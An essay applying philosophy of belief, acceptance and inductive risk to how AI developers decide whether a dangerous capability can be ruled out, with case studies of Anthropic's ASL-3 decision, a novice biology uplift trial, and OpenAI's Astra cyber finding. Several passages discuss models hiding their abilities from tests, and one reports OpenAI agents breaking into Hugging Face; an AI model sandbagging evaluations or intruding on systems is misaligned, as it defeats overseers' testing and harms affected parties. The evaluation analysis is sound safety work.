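A more awkward problem is that anyone who runs the test has already taken the threat into account, so the premise hasn't saved her any thought. Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011) illustrates what people gain by leaving possibilities out. Renzo has to return a DVD before the shop closes in twenty minutes. He can take an express train for $3, or another train for $2 that has an even chance of not stopping at the right station, in which case he will pay a $5 late fine. The second train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. He ignores the possibility that the scanner will reject his ticket and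 he will have to buy another. If he included a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, he would have twice as many outcomes to consider, and the average costs would change only to $3.0003 and $4.5002.

Renzo can't test every such assumption before he uses it, because he would miss the train and would need further assumptions to do the testing. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must take some uncertain things for granted automatically. The test is therefore best kept for the few premises that could lead to large losses. A planner can use the premises freely to draft a plan, then apply the test to the draft.

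### When there is no safe option

High stakes make a premise harder to justify only when some other option is safer. Schroeder (2017), in *The Epistemic Consequences of Forced Choice*, revisits a bank case he had used to argue this. At twenty minutes to noon on Saturday, Hannah and Sarah still have to make their deposit. One of the bank's two branches is open until noon, and they have time to try only one. Hannah remembers finding the Chapala Street branch open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If she is wrong, they will miss the deadline, but they will also miss it if they do nothing.

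In 2012 Schroeder thought that Hannah could know which branch was open in this case, despite the high stakes. He argued that the bad consequences of failing to form a belief count in favour of believing, just as the bad consequences of a false belief count against it. Andy Mueller objected that this relied on the wrong kind of reason, since a benefit of having a belief is no sign that it is true. Schroeder rejected the objection as stated, but he came to agree with much of its spirit. Although Hannah has to act, she doesn't have to form a belief about which branch is open. She can drive to Chapala Street because she thinks that branch is more likely to be open, so withholding belief need not do her much harm.

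Whether a laboratory is forced to choose between threats still affects which premises it may plan on. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two threats is real, that either would do 1,000 units of harm, and that it can guard against only one. It gives threat A a 60% chance and threat B a 40% chance. Guarding against A is best if A is the real threat, and it is also best overall, so the laboratory may plan on the premise that A is real. The same would be true if the harm were a million units. But if the laboratory could avoid both threats by accepting a delay that does 50 units of harm, it would need to be more than 95% sure of A to use that premise.

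### What the stakes change

Everyone in this debate can agree that the researcher with a 1% credence should run the 2-unit check. They disagree about whether she still believes the threat is unreal when she decides to run it.

On the threshold view, to believe something is to be confident enough of it, and the stakes determine how confident that is. *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (Weatherson 2005) proposed roughly that people believe a claim if assuming it would not change their preferences among the options they are seriously considering. When the researcher is planning a lunchtime talk, assuming that there is no threat doesn't change her preferences, so she believes it. When she is deciding about the check, the same assumption would make her skip it, so she doesn't believe it. Her justified credence in a threat is 1% in both cases. On this account, the stakes affect what counts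 as believing but not how confident the evidence entitles anyone to be.

Ross and Schroeder found several problems with this view. It makes no practical difference to most people whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. Assuming either answer would leave their preferences unchanged, so they would seem to believe both. Weatherson had tried to prevent this by requiring a credence above 50%. But an American penny has a 50.05% chance of landing heads, and someone who knows this need not believe that the next penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads. High confidence also seems different from belief because, if the threat proves real, a researcher who believed it unreal was wrong, but one who gave it a 1% chance can say that she never ruled it out.

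In response, Weatherson has added a condition to the theory. To believe something, a person must also be willing to take it for granted in at least some possible decision, which nobody would do with the xylophonist's penny.

Ross and Schroeder themselves think that the researcher keeps her belief but stops relying on it. They take a belief to involve a standing disposition to treat a claim as true in reasoning. This disposition works automatically, but an obvious danger can override it. Stella, for example, is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Suppose someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and is killed if she is wrong. She should refuse, but it seems absurd to say that the offer makes her stop believing that steel is stronger.

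Weatherson thinks it more absurd to say that she still believes steel is stronger. If she believes this and understands the terms, she should conclude that taking the bet will win her a penny, which she would like, and cost her nothing. So Ross and Schroeder have to say that she is rational either not to draw this obvious conclusion or to turn down what she believes is free money. Weatherson would rather say that her belief lapses while the bet is on offer.

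It is also doubtful that every belief includes a disposition to reason from it. Suppose a creature were like a human being except that all her reasoning took place in one part of her brain. If surgeons removed that part, she could no longer reason, but she could still remember that Paris is in France, say so when asked, and be surprised to learn otherwise. It would be hard to deny that she believes it. The disposition would then not be essential to belief, but it may still accompany the beliefs of ordinary people, and only that matters for planning.

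Others deny that the stakes of a decision affect what a person knows or may believe. Lutz and Locke independently explained the bank cases by what speakers convey. Believing something normally involves being ready to rely on it, so someone who says "Hannah knows the bank will be open" suggests that she can rely on it. She can't when her house is at risk, so the remark sounds wrong even if it is true. On this account the researcher may go on believing, and perhaps knowing, that there is no threat, but should run the check anyway. Locke does concede to encroachment that the stakes people normally face can affect what they know, even though the stakes of the decision in front of them do not.

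### Beliefs that come and go

If belief depends on the stakes, it should change whenever they do. Schroeder illustrates the problem with Sam, who is riding a Ferris wheel and is 98% sure that her seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out. She can act as if it will hold at the bottom, where she would fall only four feet if it broke, but not at the top, where the fall would kill her. If her belief follows the stakes, she gains and loses it on every turn of the wheel without learning anything about the seatbelt.

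Such a person could make two bets that together guarantee a loss. At the top, Sam would pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the belt would break. At the bottom she believes that it will hold, so she would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does. She would then have spent $1.01 on two tickets that together pay $1. A defender of the threshold view can avoid this by saying that people should bet on their credences alone, in which case Sam would pay no more than 98 cents for the second ticket. But at the bottom Sam still holds a belief that she expects to give up a minute later for reasons unrelated to its truth.

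Schroeder accepts that this would be irrational, but he thinks that pragmatic encroachment doesn't require it. He treats forming a belief as adopting a long-term policy of relying on a claim, so the policy has to be judged over all the decisions in which the person might use the claim. Suppose that taking the threat's absence for granted would save the researcher 0.1 units of effort in each of 100 small decisions, or 10 in all, but would sometimes lead her to skip a 2-unit check that she should have run, with an average loss of 10 − 2 = 8 units each time. The policy is still worth having if this happens once, but not if it happens twice, because she then loses 16 units and saves only 10.

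On this view, a single dangerous decision will rarely make a belief irrational, especially if the danger is obvious enough to make the person stop and think. Hannah can believe that the bank will be open on Saturday and still queue on Friday for peace of mind. Schroeder therefore stops using the bank cases as examples of encroachment. He prefers cases in which the stakes stay high, such as believing that you are not allergic to penicillin. A mistake could be very dangerous whenever you need an antibiotic, and taking a different one is little trouble, so you should want strong evidence before believing this. A laboratory's belief that its models don't hide their abilities looks similar, since it could affect every release.

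Schroeder's proposal removes most of the instability. The stakes of forming a belief already include the future harm expected from error, so nobody can be in a low-stakes situation now while expecting a high-stakes one later. The stakes can predictably fall, as when a danger passes, and it may then become reasonable to form a belief on evidence that was not enough before. Schroeder thinks this is harmless, because someone who hasn't yet formed a belief isn't committed to anything she expects to give up. But a laboratory can't foresee every use of its beliefs. If it forms a belief about its models while it is only writing research papers, and later unexpectedly starts selling them, it will have to reconsider the belief even if it has learned nothing new about the models.

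### Whether acceptance is enough

Acceptance seems to explain the role of stakes with fewer problems than encroachment does. The test for premises needs only the researcher's credence, her options and their results. Her credence in the threat stays at 1%, and the stakes determine whether she may use the threat's absence as a premise. If a check becomes easier or harder to run, she can change her premise without changing what she believes or knows. Philosophers of science have long made a similar argument about accepting hypotheses, under the name of inductive risk.

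Acceptance is also needed for cases that no theory of belief can cover. Cohen's lawyer, for example, might accept that his client is not guilty while being sure of his guilt. Keith Frankish holds that believing something means having a policy of using it as a premise. Ross and Schroeder object that, on this view, a person could believe a claim while being certain that it is false.

Weatherson, however, suspects that much of what philosophers call acceptance is belief that responds to a person's interests. When he reads about a proposed minimum price for alcohol, he predicts its effects with a simple graph of supply and demand, but he wouldn't use the same graph for a change in the minimum wage. Some philosophers would say he never believes the model and only accepts it for certain purposes. He says he does believe it when he is thinking about alcohol, much as a driver relies on a street directory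 that would be no use on a hike. He may be right about many working assumptions, though not about the lawyer's.

In a 2012 paper, Fantl and McGrath raise a more serious challenge, because it concerns reasoning in general and not only knowledge. Suppose you are in bed at one in the morning after making large changes to a paper your career depends on. Your new software should have just backed up the file. If the fact that the file is backed up is a reason to believe that it will be there in the morning, it is also a reason to believe that getting up to check would be a waste of time, and therefore a reason to stay in bed. Fantl and McGrath can find no point in this chain at which someone could sensibly say that the fact stops being a good reason. So if the stakes are too high for you to stay in bed because of the backup, they are also too high for you to use the backup as a reason to believe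 that the file will be there in the morning.

One possible answer is that the backup does give you a reason to stay in bed, but the danger defeats it. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines such replies. The problem with this answer is that nobody weighs reasons that way. You can weigh the shorter walk across a frozen pond against the chance of slipping, but you can't sensibly weigh the fact that the file is backed up against the risk that it isn't. People do say, "It's backed up, but I'd better check just in case." Fantl and McGrath think that people who say this are wavering over whether to rely on the backup at all.

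A defender of acceptance can answer that you never had to assert flatly that the file was backed up. You could plan tomorrow's meeting on the premise that it was, remembering that the plan depends on this, and still use your credence that it was backed up to decide whether to get up and check. You can do both without contradiction as long as you don't use conclusions from the planning when you decide whether to get up. This answer doesn't help someone who says without qualification that the file will be there in the morning and then gets up to check. Fantl and McGrath's argument still applies to unqualified beliefs and claims to know.

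Acceptance is therefore enough for planning, and the remaining dispute is mostly about what people may claim to know. Suppose the researcher with a 1% credence tells the person deciding about a release, "We know this threat isn't real." She is wrong to claim knowledge at such high stakes if Fantl and McGrath are right, whereas if Lutz is right she may be telling the truth but still suggests that it is safe to skip the check. Either way, she should say that she puts the chance at 1% and that skipping the check would be reasonable only if the chance were below 0.2%.

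## How much evidence is needed before a risk is dismissed

A researcher who reports a 1% chance of a threat leaves someone else to decide whether 1% is low enough to set the threat aside. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can hand over that decision. They were mainly asking whether science can be free of moral values, but their arguments also apply to how much evidence a laboratory needs before it treats a danger as absent.

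### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make moral judgments as part of their scientific work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

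Other writers had already noted that values influence which problems scientists study. Rudner thought this proved little, since a critic can reply that scientists choose a problem before the science begins. His own argument is about a step within the scientific method, one that statisticians take whenever they choose a significance level. A statistician who tests at the 5% level will report an effect in about one in twenty cases where there is none. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about 5% or the other usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

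Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* traces the term "inductive risk" to Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh how bad it would be to be wrong. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the whole batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts that the batch is safe by the vet's standard, the doctor may rely on it too readily. If the scientist insists on the doctor's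 standard, the monkey may go without the vaccine. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough. The problem is even clearer for scientific laws, because people use them in countless decisions where errors have different consequences.

A laboratory's tests of an AI model also have several users. The researcher designing an experiment is like the vet, and the person deciding on a release is like the doctor. If the testers report only that the model "lacks dangerous abilities", neither can tell whose standard of evidence the testers applied.

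Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He said that a scientist who concludes that a hypothesis is 90% probable accepts a second hypothesis, namely that the first has a probability of 90%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept the second hypothesis either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

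The philosopher Daniel Steel has since defended Rudner on this point, as McKaughan and Elliott (2015) report in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*. Steel argues that people's degrees of belief are often vague, and that people sometimes recognise that their own are unreasonable, perhaps because they come from a phobia. A scientist who gives a definite probability has therefore often chosen to adopt it, and has to consider what would happen if it were wrong. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would object that an adopted figure is redundant if it matches what the scientist believes and deceptive if it doesn't. Steel's argument works best against people who insist on a single number, because a researcher whose credence in a threat is somewhere between 2% and 20% can report that range, which leaves much less to choose.

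### Levi's scientific standards

In his 1960 reply to Rudner, Isaac Levi kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi 1982) describes Levi's argument that a person can accept a hypothesis without a practical aim, so accepting it is different from deciding to act on it. Scientists do need a minimum probability for acceptance, but the rules of scientific inference could set it, and a scientist committed to those rules would need no further value judgments. In 1960 Levi left open whether the rules would give every investigator the same minimum. If they don't, investigators need some other way to choose, and Rudner would say that they choose by how much they mind each kind of mistake.

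Audi largely agrees with Levi. He distinguishes whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is probable enough to act on. A scientist might accept that a new drug is not toxic, oppose putting it into general use until there is more evidence, and still take it in a life-or-death emergency.

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "acceptance". Audi takes scientific acceptance to include belief, so for him the question is when scientists should come to believe a hypothesis. Rudner's examples of the drug and the belt buckles are about when someone should rely on a hypothesis. A safety team could follow Levi and use a fixed standard of 95% for everything it publishes. It would then have to warn readers not to treat a finding that a model lacks some ability as a recommendation to release the model.

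### Where values may enter

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in a 2000 paper and a 2009 book. She distinguishes two roles for values, which Elliott (2011) examines in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*. Values play a direct role when they are reasons to accept a claim, as when a company accepts that its product is safe because it wants to sell it. They play an indirect role when they affect only how much evidence someone demands. Douglas thinks moral and political values should rarely play a direct role in judging a hypothesis, but may always play an indirect one. She also extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, such as deciding whether an ambiguous tissue sample shows a tumour, where an error could already harm someone.

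Elliott finds it hard to say exactly what separates the direct role from the indirect role. Suppose scientists declare a pesticide safe, regulators allow people to be exposed to it, and cancer rates rise. Douglas sometimes says the direct role concerns the direct consequences of a choice and the indirect role concerns the consequences of error, but these cancers seem to be both kinds of consequence. Elliott thinks the distinction may work as an ideal but is not much use for policing scientists. An outsider who sees a company settle for weak evidence can seldom tell whether it judged that a mistake would do little harm or wanted a convenient answer.

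In *Cognitive Attitudes and Values in Science*, Elliott and Willmes (2012) argue that philosophers could say more clearly where values belong if they separated acceptance from belief. They apply the distinction to a case from the study of human origins. McKaughan and Elliott explain that because people can choose what to accept, practical values can influence acceptance in ways they arguably cannot influence belief.

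McKaughan and Elliott borrow an example from Keith Frankish. You believe that the gun in your desk drawer is unloaded, and someone offers you a small sum to aim it at a person you love and pull the trigger. You can reasonably refuse to rely on your belief, even though you have learned nothing new about the gun. Your love for that person affects what you accept, but it should not affect how likely you think it is that the gun is loaded.

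A safety team's values may affect which premises it uses, but not the probabilities it assigns. In *Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013), Steel uses Cohen's account of acceptance to answer the objection that Rudner confused accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. If accepting a claim means using it as a premise, the harm an error would cause can matter before anyone acts on the claim.

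Jeffrey's advice therefore suits the people who test a model, and Rudner's argument applies to whoever uses their results. But many developers ask testers for a verdict, such as whether a model has reached a certain danger level, so somebody has to turn a probability into a yes or a no. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. A tester who has to give a verdict is in a similar position.

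### How little a clean test may prove

Suppose a team gives a 10% chance to a model's having a dangerous ability. It runs a test that would detect the ability 60% of the time if the model had it, and would never raise a false alarm. The test finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model has the ability is now

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4.3%

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and the test would catch 60 of them and miss 40. The other 900 would also pass, so 40 of the 940 models that pass, or about 4.3%, would be dangerous. A clean result therefore cuts the risk by more than half, from 10% to 4.3%, but that is still far too high for many purposes. The limit in the earlier release example was 0.5%. To get below it with one clean result, the team would need a test that detected the ability at least 95.5% of the time.

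Testers can estimate a detection rate by planting known cases of the danger. For example, they could train some models to have the ability and conceal it, then count how many the test catches. Establishing a high rate takes many cases. If the true detection rate were only 86%, the test would have about a 5% chance of catching all of 20 planted cases. To support a rate of at least 95.5% with the same confidence, it would have to catch about 65 without a miss. Even then, the planted cases might be easier to catch than real ones.

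The team could instead repeat a weaker test. If four tests each detect the ability 60% of the time, and their failures are independent, a dangerous model has a 0.4⁴ = 2.6% chance of passing them all. Four clean results would reduce the team's credence to about 0.3%. But the tests may share a weakness. If one in five dangerous models would hide its ability from every test of this type, the team's credence could not fall below 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%, however many such tests it ran. To reduce it further, the team would need another type of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

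A test also has to resemble the threat. If the worry is that people with good tools will spend months extracting help from a model, an afternoon of simple questions is unlikely to detect the danger, even if the model answers every question as well as it can. Failing to find a statistically significant effect may also mean very little. The usual 5% level limits false alarms, but someone who wants to dismiss a danger needs to know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

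### Claude Opus 4 and the novices

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level in its safety policy for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The added safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and controls to make the model harder to steal.

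Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections. It was still investigating, and said it might return to the weaker protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

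The policy places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the higher level applies when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Its decision to start early did not rest on the test results alone. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply the higher level to its next, most advanced model, so that the safeguards would be ready before they were essential and the company could learn from running them.

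Soon after the release, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues began an unusually direct test of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the programs that normally block dangerous requests.

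The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

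The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant. The AI group also got further on average, and more people in it than in the internet group finished the step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

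So few people finished that the main comparison had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose that before the trial someone had given a 10% chance that the models doubled a novice's odds and a 90% chance that they made no difference. A trial with this power would fail to find a significant effect 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore reduce the 10% to about 7%. The actual figures are slightly stronger evidence against a large benefit, because slightly fewer of the AI group finished.

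Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. It suggested that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, and the best guess is a modest improvement. This is much better evidence than "no significant difference" alone, particularly against the idea that the models of that summer made laboratory work easy for beginners.

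The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4. Anthropic had to decide before the trial began, and the trial did not test Opus 4 separately. Hong and colleagues also did not test the whole route to a weapon. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Some of these choices made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, but others may have hidden ways AI could help. The participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

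The trial supports even weaker conclusions about later models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and they mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer of the errors that held participants back. Researchers can run computer-based tests on new models more quickly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study that gave 57 novices written questions and programming tasks. But Hong and colleagues found that good scores on such questions may exaggerate how much a model helps in the laboratory. A planner who wants to dismiss the danger from a later model needs either a new trial or a good argument that the model is no more helpful than those of mid-2025.

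### OpenAI and Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

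OpenAI reached this conclusion from a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments and published the news the next day, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal use that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI could not safely wait until it was ready to sell the model. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, and a model with these abilities might do damage during a test.

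OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still called the evidence preliminary. By then, monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but this followed a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it was not a response to the Astra results alone.

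On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

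The previously unknown flaws are the most convincing evidence, because a model can recite a known attack from memory but cannot have memorised one that nobody had published. Failing a test is strong evidence of danger if a harmless model would almost never fail it, and passing is strong evidence of safety if a dangerous model would almost never pass.

In August, OpenAI planned as though Astra were at the Critical level without yet believing that it was. It came to believe this in September. Whether the August decision was right depends on what OpenAI knew at the time and on how the burden of the precautions compared with the loss they might prevent, so the September finding does not by itself show that the decision was right. The precautions could have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

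OpenAI had recently made the opposite mistake, in effect relying on a model to lack an ability that it turned out to have. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

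### Whether anyone can ever rule a danger out

A critic could object that "we cannot rule it out" is always true. Rudner himself began from the premise that no hypothesis is ever completely verified. If developers must take precautions against a danger until they rule it out, they will have to take them against every imaginable danger in every model, whatever their tests find.

Jeffrey criticised a similar rule in 1956. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that people who cannot assign probabilities should choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called this an extreme of caution, because it amounts to assuming that nature is an opponent who always picks what would hurt us most. He conceded that such caution is sometimes wise, but said we lacked an account of when. One plausible case is a model that may be hiding its abilities, since its failures would not be random.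 That possibility is a reason to doubt particular tests, but it does not justify ignoring probabilities altogether.

Developers have ruled out dangers without demanding certainty. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, and that Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested alongside Opus 4, was not close to the threshold. It also decided that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level, and therefore not at the Critical level. The companies may have been wrong about some of these models.

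These were the easier cases, however. Anthropic says that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it. Near a threshold, a developer will usually fail to rule the danger out, so the critic is right that the standard will almost always call for precautions. This seems acceptable if the precautions are moderate and the developer can withdraw them later. It would be much harder to defend if the developer had to abandon the model. OpenAI went on to prepare Astra for release with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

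Even moderate precautions inconvenience other people. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity. If a company took similar measures against every imaginable danger, its product would soon be unusable. Anthropic and OpenAI each had evidence beyond the bare possibility of harm, since their models had done markedly better than earlier ones on tests related to a specific threat.

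The objection is much weaker once a developer says how low the probability has to be. With a limit of 0.5%, the team in the earlier example could rule out the danger with four clean results from independent tests. If one dangerous model in five could defeat every such test, the team could not get the probability below 2.2%, however many tests it ran, and would be right to say it had not ruled out the danger. To meet the standard, it would then need better tests, or precautions easy enough to be worth taking at 2.2%.

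Neither company's announcement gives such a figure. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated their value judgments precisely, and he warned that making those judgments unconsciously leaves part of the scientific method "out of control". When a company says only that it has or has not ruled out a danger, outsiders cannot tell whether it would tolerate a chance of 1% or only 0.01%, or whether it will hold its next model to the same standard.

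## Keeping accepted assumptions under review

Stating a limit such as 0.5% helps only if people keep comparing it with an honest estimate of the risk. Someone who plans for a year assuming that a threat is absent may slowly come to believe it, and then see no reason to check again. Soter warned of this, but her evidence was indirect. Competitive debating offers a more direct test, because debaters regularly defend claims they did not choose.

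### Debaters who persuade themselves

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers announce a motion, for example that the EU was wrong to introduce freedom of movement, and randomly assign teams to argue for or against it. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up. Since nobody picks a side, a gap in belief that appears between the two sides after the assignment is very probably caused by it.

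In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered questions about 19 motions. They did so at the start of the tournament, again after preparing their speeches, and once more after the hour-long debate. The questions covered:

- the probability of a factual claim that would help one side, such as that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good;
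- the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates on it in other rooms, which kept the debaters' confidence in their own skill out of the answer;
- how to divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

The first two answers were in effect bets. A debater who gave a claim a probability *r* won a cash prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who answered 70% would have a 91% chance of the prize if the claim was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Debaters do best under this rule by reporting what they really think, so one who only pretended to be convinced would expect to win less.

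Before the draw, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters proposing the motion rated the facts that suited them about 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. The gap between the sides on the charity money was only a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily be chance. After the debate it grew to a fifth of a step and was statistically significant.

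After an hour of listening to the other side, the two groups were still 5 points apart in factual beliefs and 8 points apart in confidence. Neither gap had changed by enough to rule out chance. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more of their opponents' arguments afterwards than before. At the online tournaments, about four-fifths of the gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day.

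More experienced debaters showed less than half the usual gap on facts, but they were just as biased about which side would win. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. This is weak evidence about very high stakes, though, because Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that biased answers cost a debater only about €2 even when the prize was €50.

Comparing the debaters with the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, suggests that both groups of debaters moved about equally, so a gap of 7 points means each moved about 3.5. On average, then, people mostly, but not entirely, kept what they argued separate from what they believed. The average effect in earlier laboratory studies was about five times as large, possibly because those studies used more divisive topics or because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

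### From debaters to researchers

Self-persuasion is hard to detect among researchers because they choose their assumptions. If everyone on a project that assumes models are honest also believes it, they may have joined because they already believed it. The debaters show that arguing for a side can shift people's beliefs even when their prior beliefs didn't determine which side they argued. It is unknown whether choosing the side makes the shift bigger or smaller. A person who chose her premise may already be close to believing it, which would make the shift smaller, or she may look harder for reasons to think she chose well, which would make it bigger.

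Fleisher's entomologist, who defends a theory in print for years while doubting it, is the closest match to a debater. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to the time people spent thinking up arguments for their own side. A researcher who skips a four-day check to save time isn't thinking up arguments that the check was unnecessary, though she may start if a reviewer asks about it.

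A shift of the size seen in the debates would seldom change a decision about AI risk. Moving from 50% to 53.5% multiplies the odds by about 1.15. If working on the premise that a threat was absent shifted a researcher's odds by the same factor, her credence in the threat would fall from 10% to about 8.8%. That would change her decision only if her limit for setting the threat aside lay between the two figures. But the debaters had 15 minutes and a researcher may have ten years, and nobody has measured whether the effect builds up.

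Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking anyway. A team can write down its credence before the work begins, as the debaters did in their first survey, and ask someone outside the project for a second estimate. Adjudicators at the online tournaments predicted the bias fairly well, expecting gaps of 10.5 points on facts and 7.7 on confidence, when the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. So people in debating know about self-persuasion, yet debaters still do it, which suggests that a warning alone won't be enough.

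Making people argue the other side may help more. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards, although the gap between proposers and opponents persisted. Many debaters were speaking against their own politics, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep defending it. A researcher who spends a week building the best case against her own premise might recover more of her original doubt than one who listens to a critic's talk, though nobody has tried this on researchers.

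### Premises that belong to an organisation

Many of the premises in a safety plan belong to a laboratory rather than to any one person. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. The members need not believe it themselves, but they owe it to one another not to contradict it when they speak for the group. A member who disagrees should make clear that she is giving only her own opinion.

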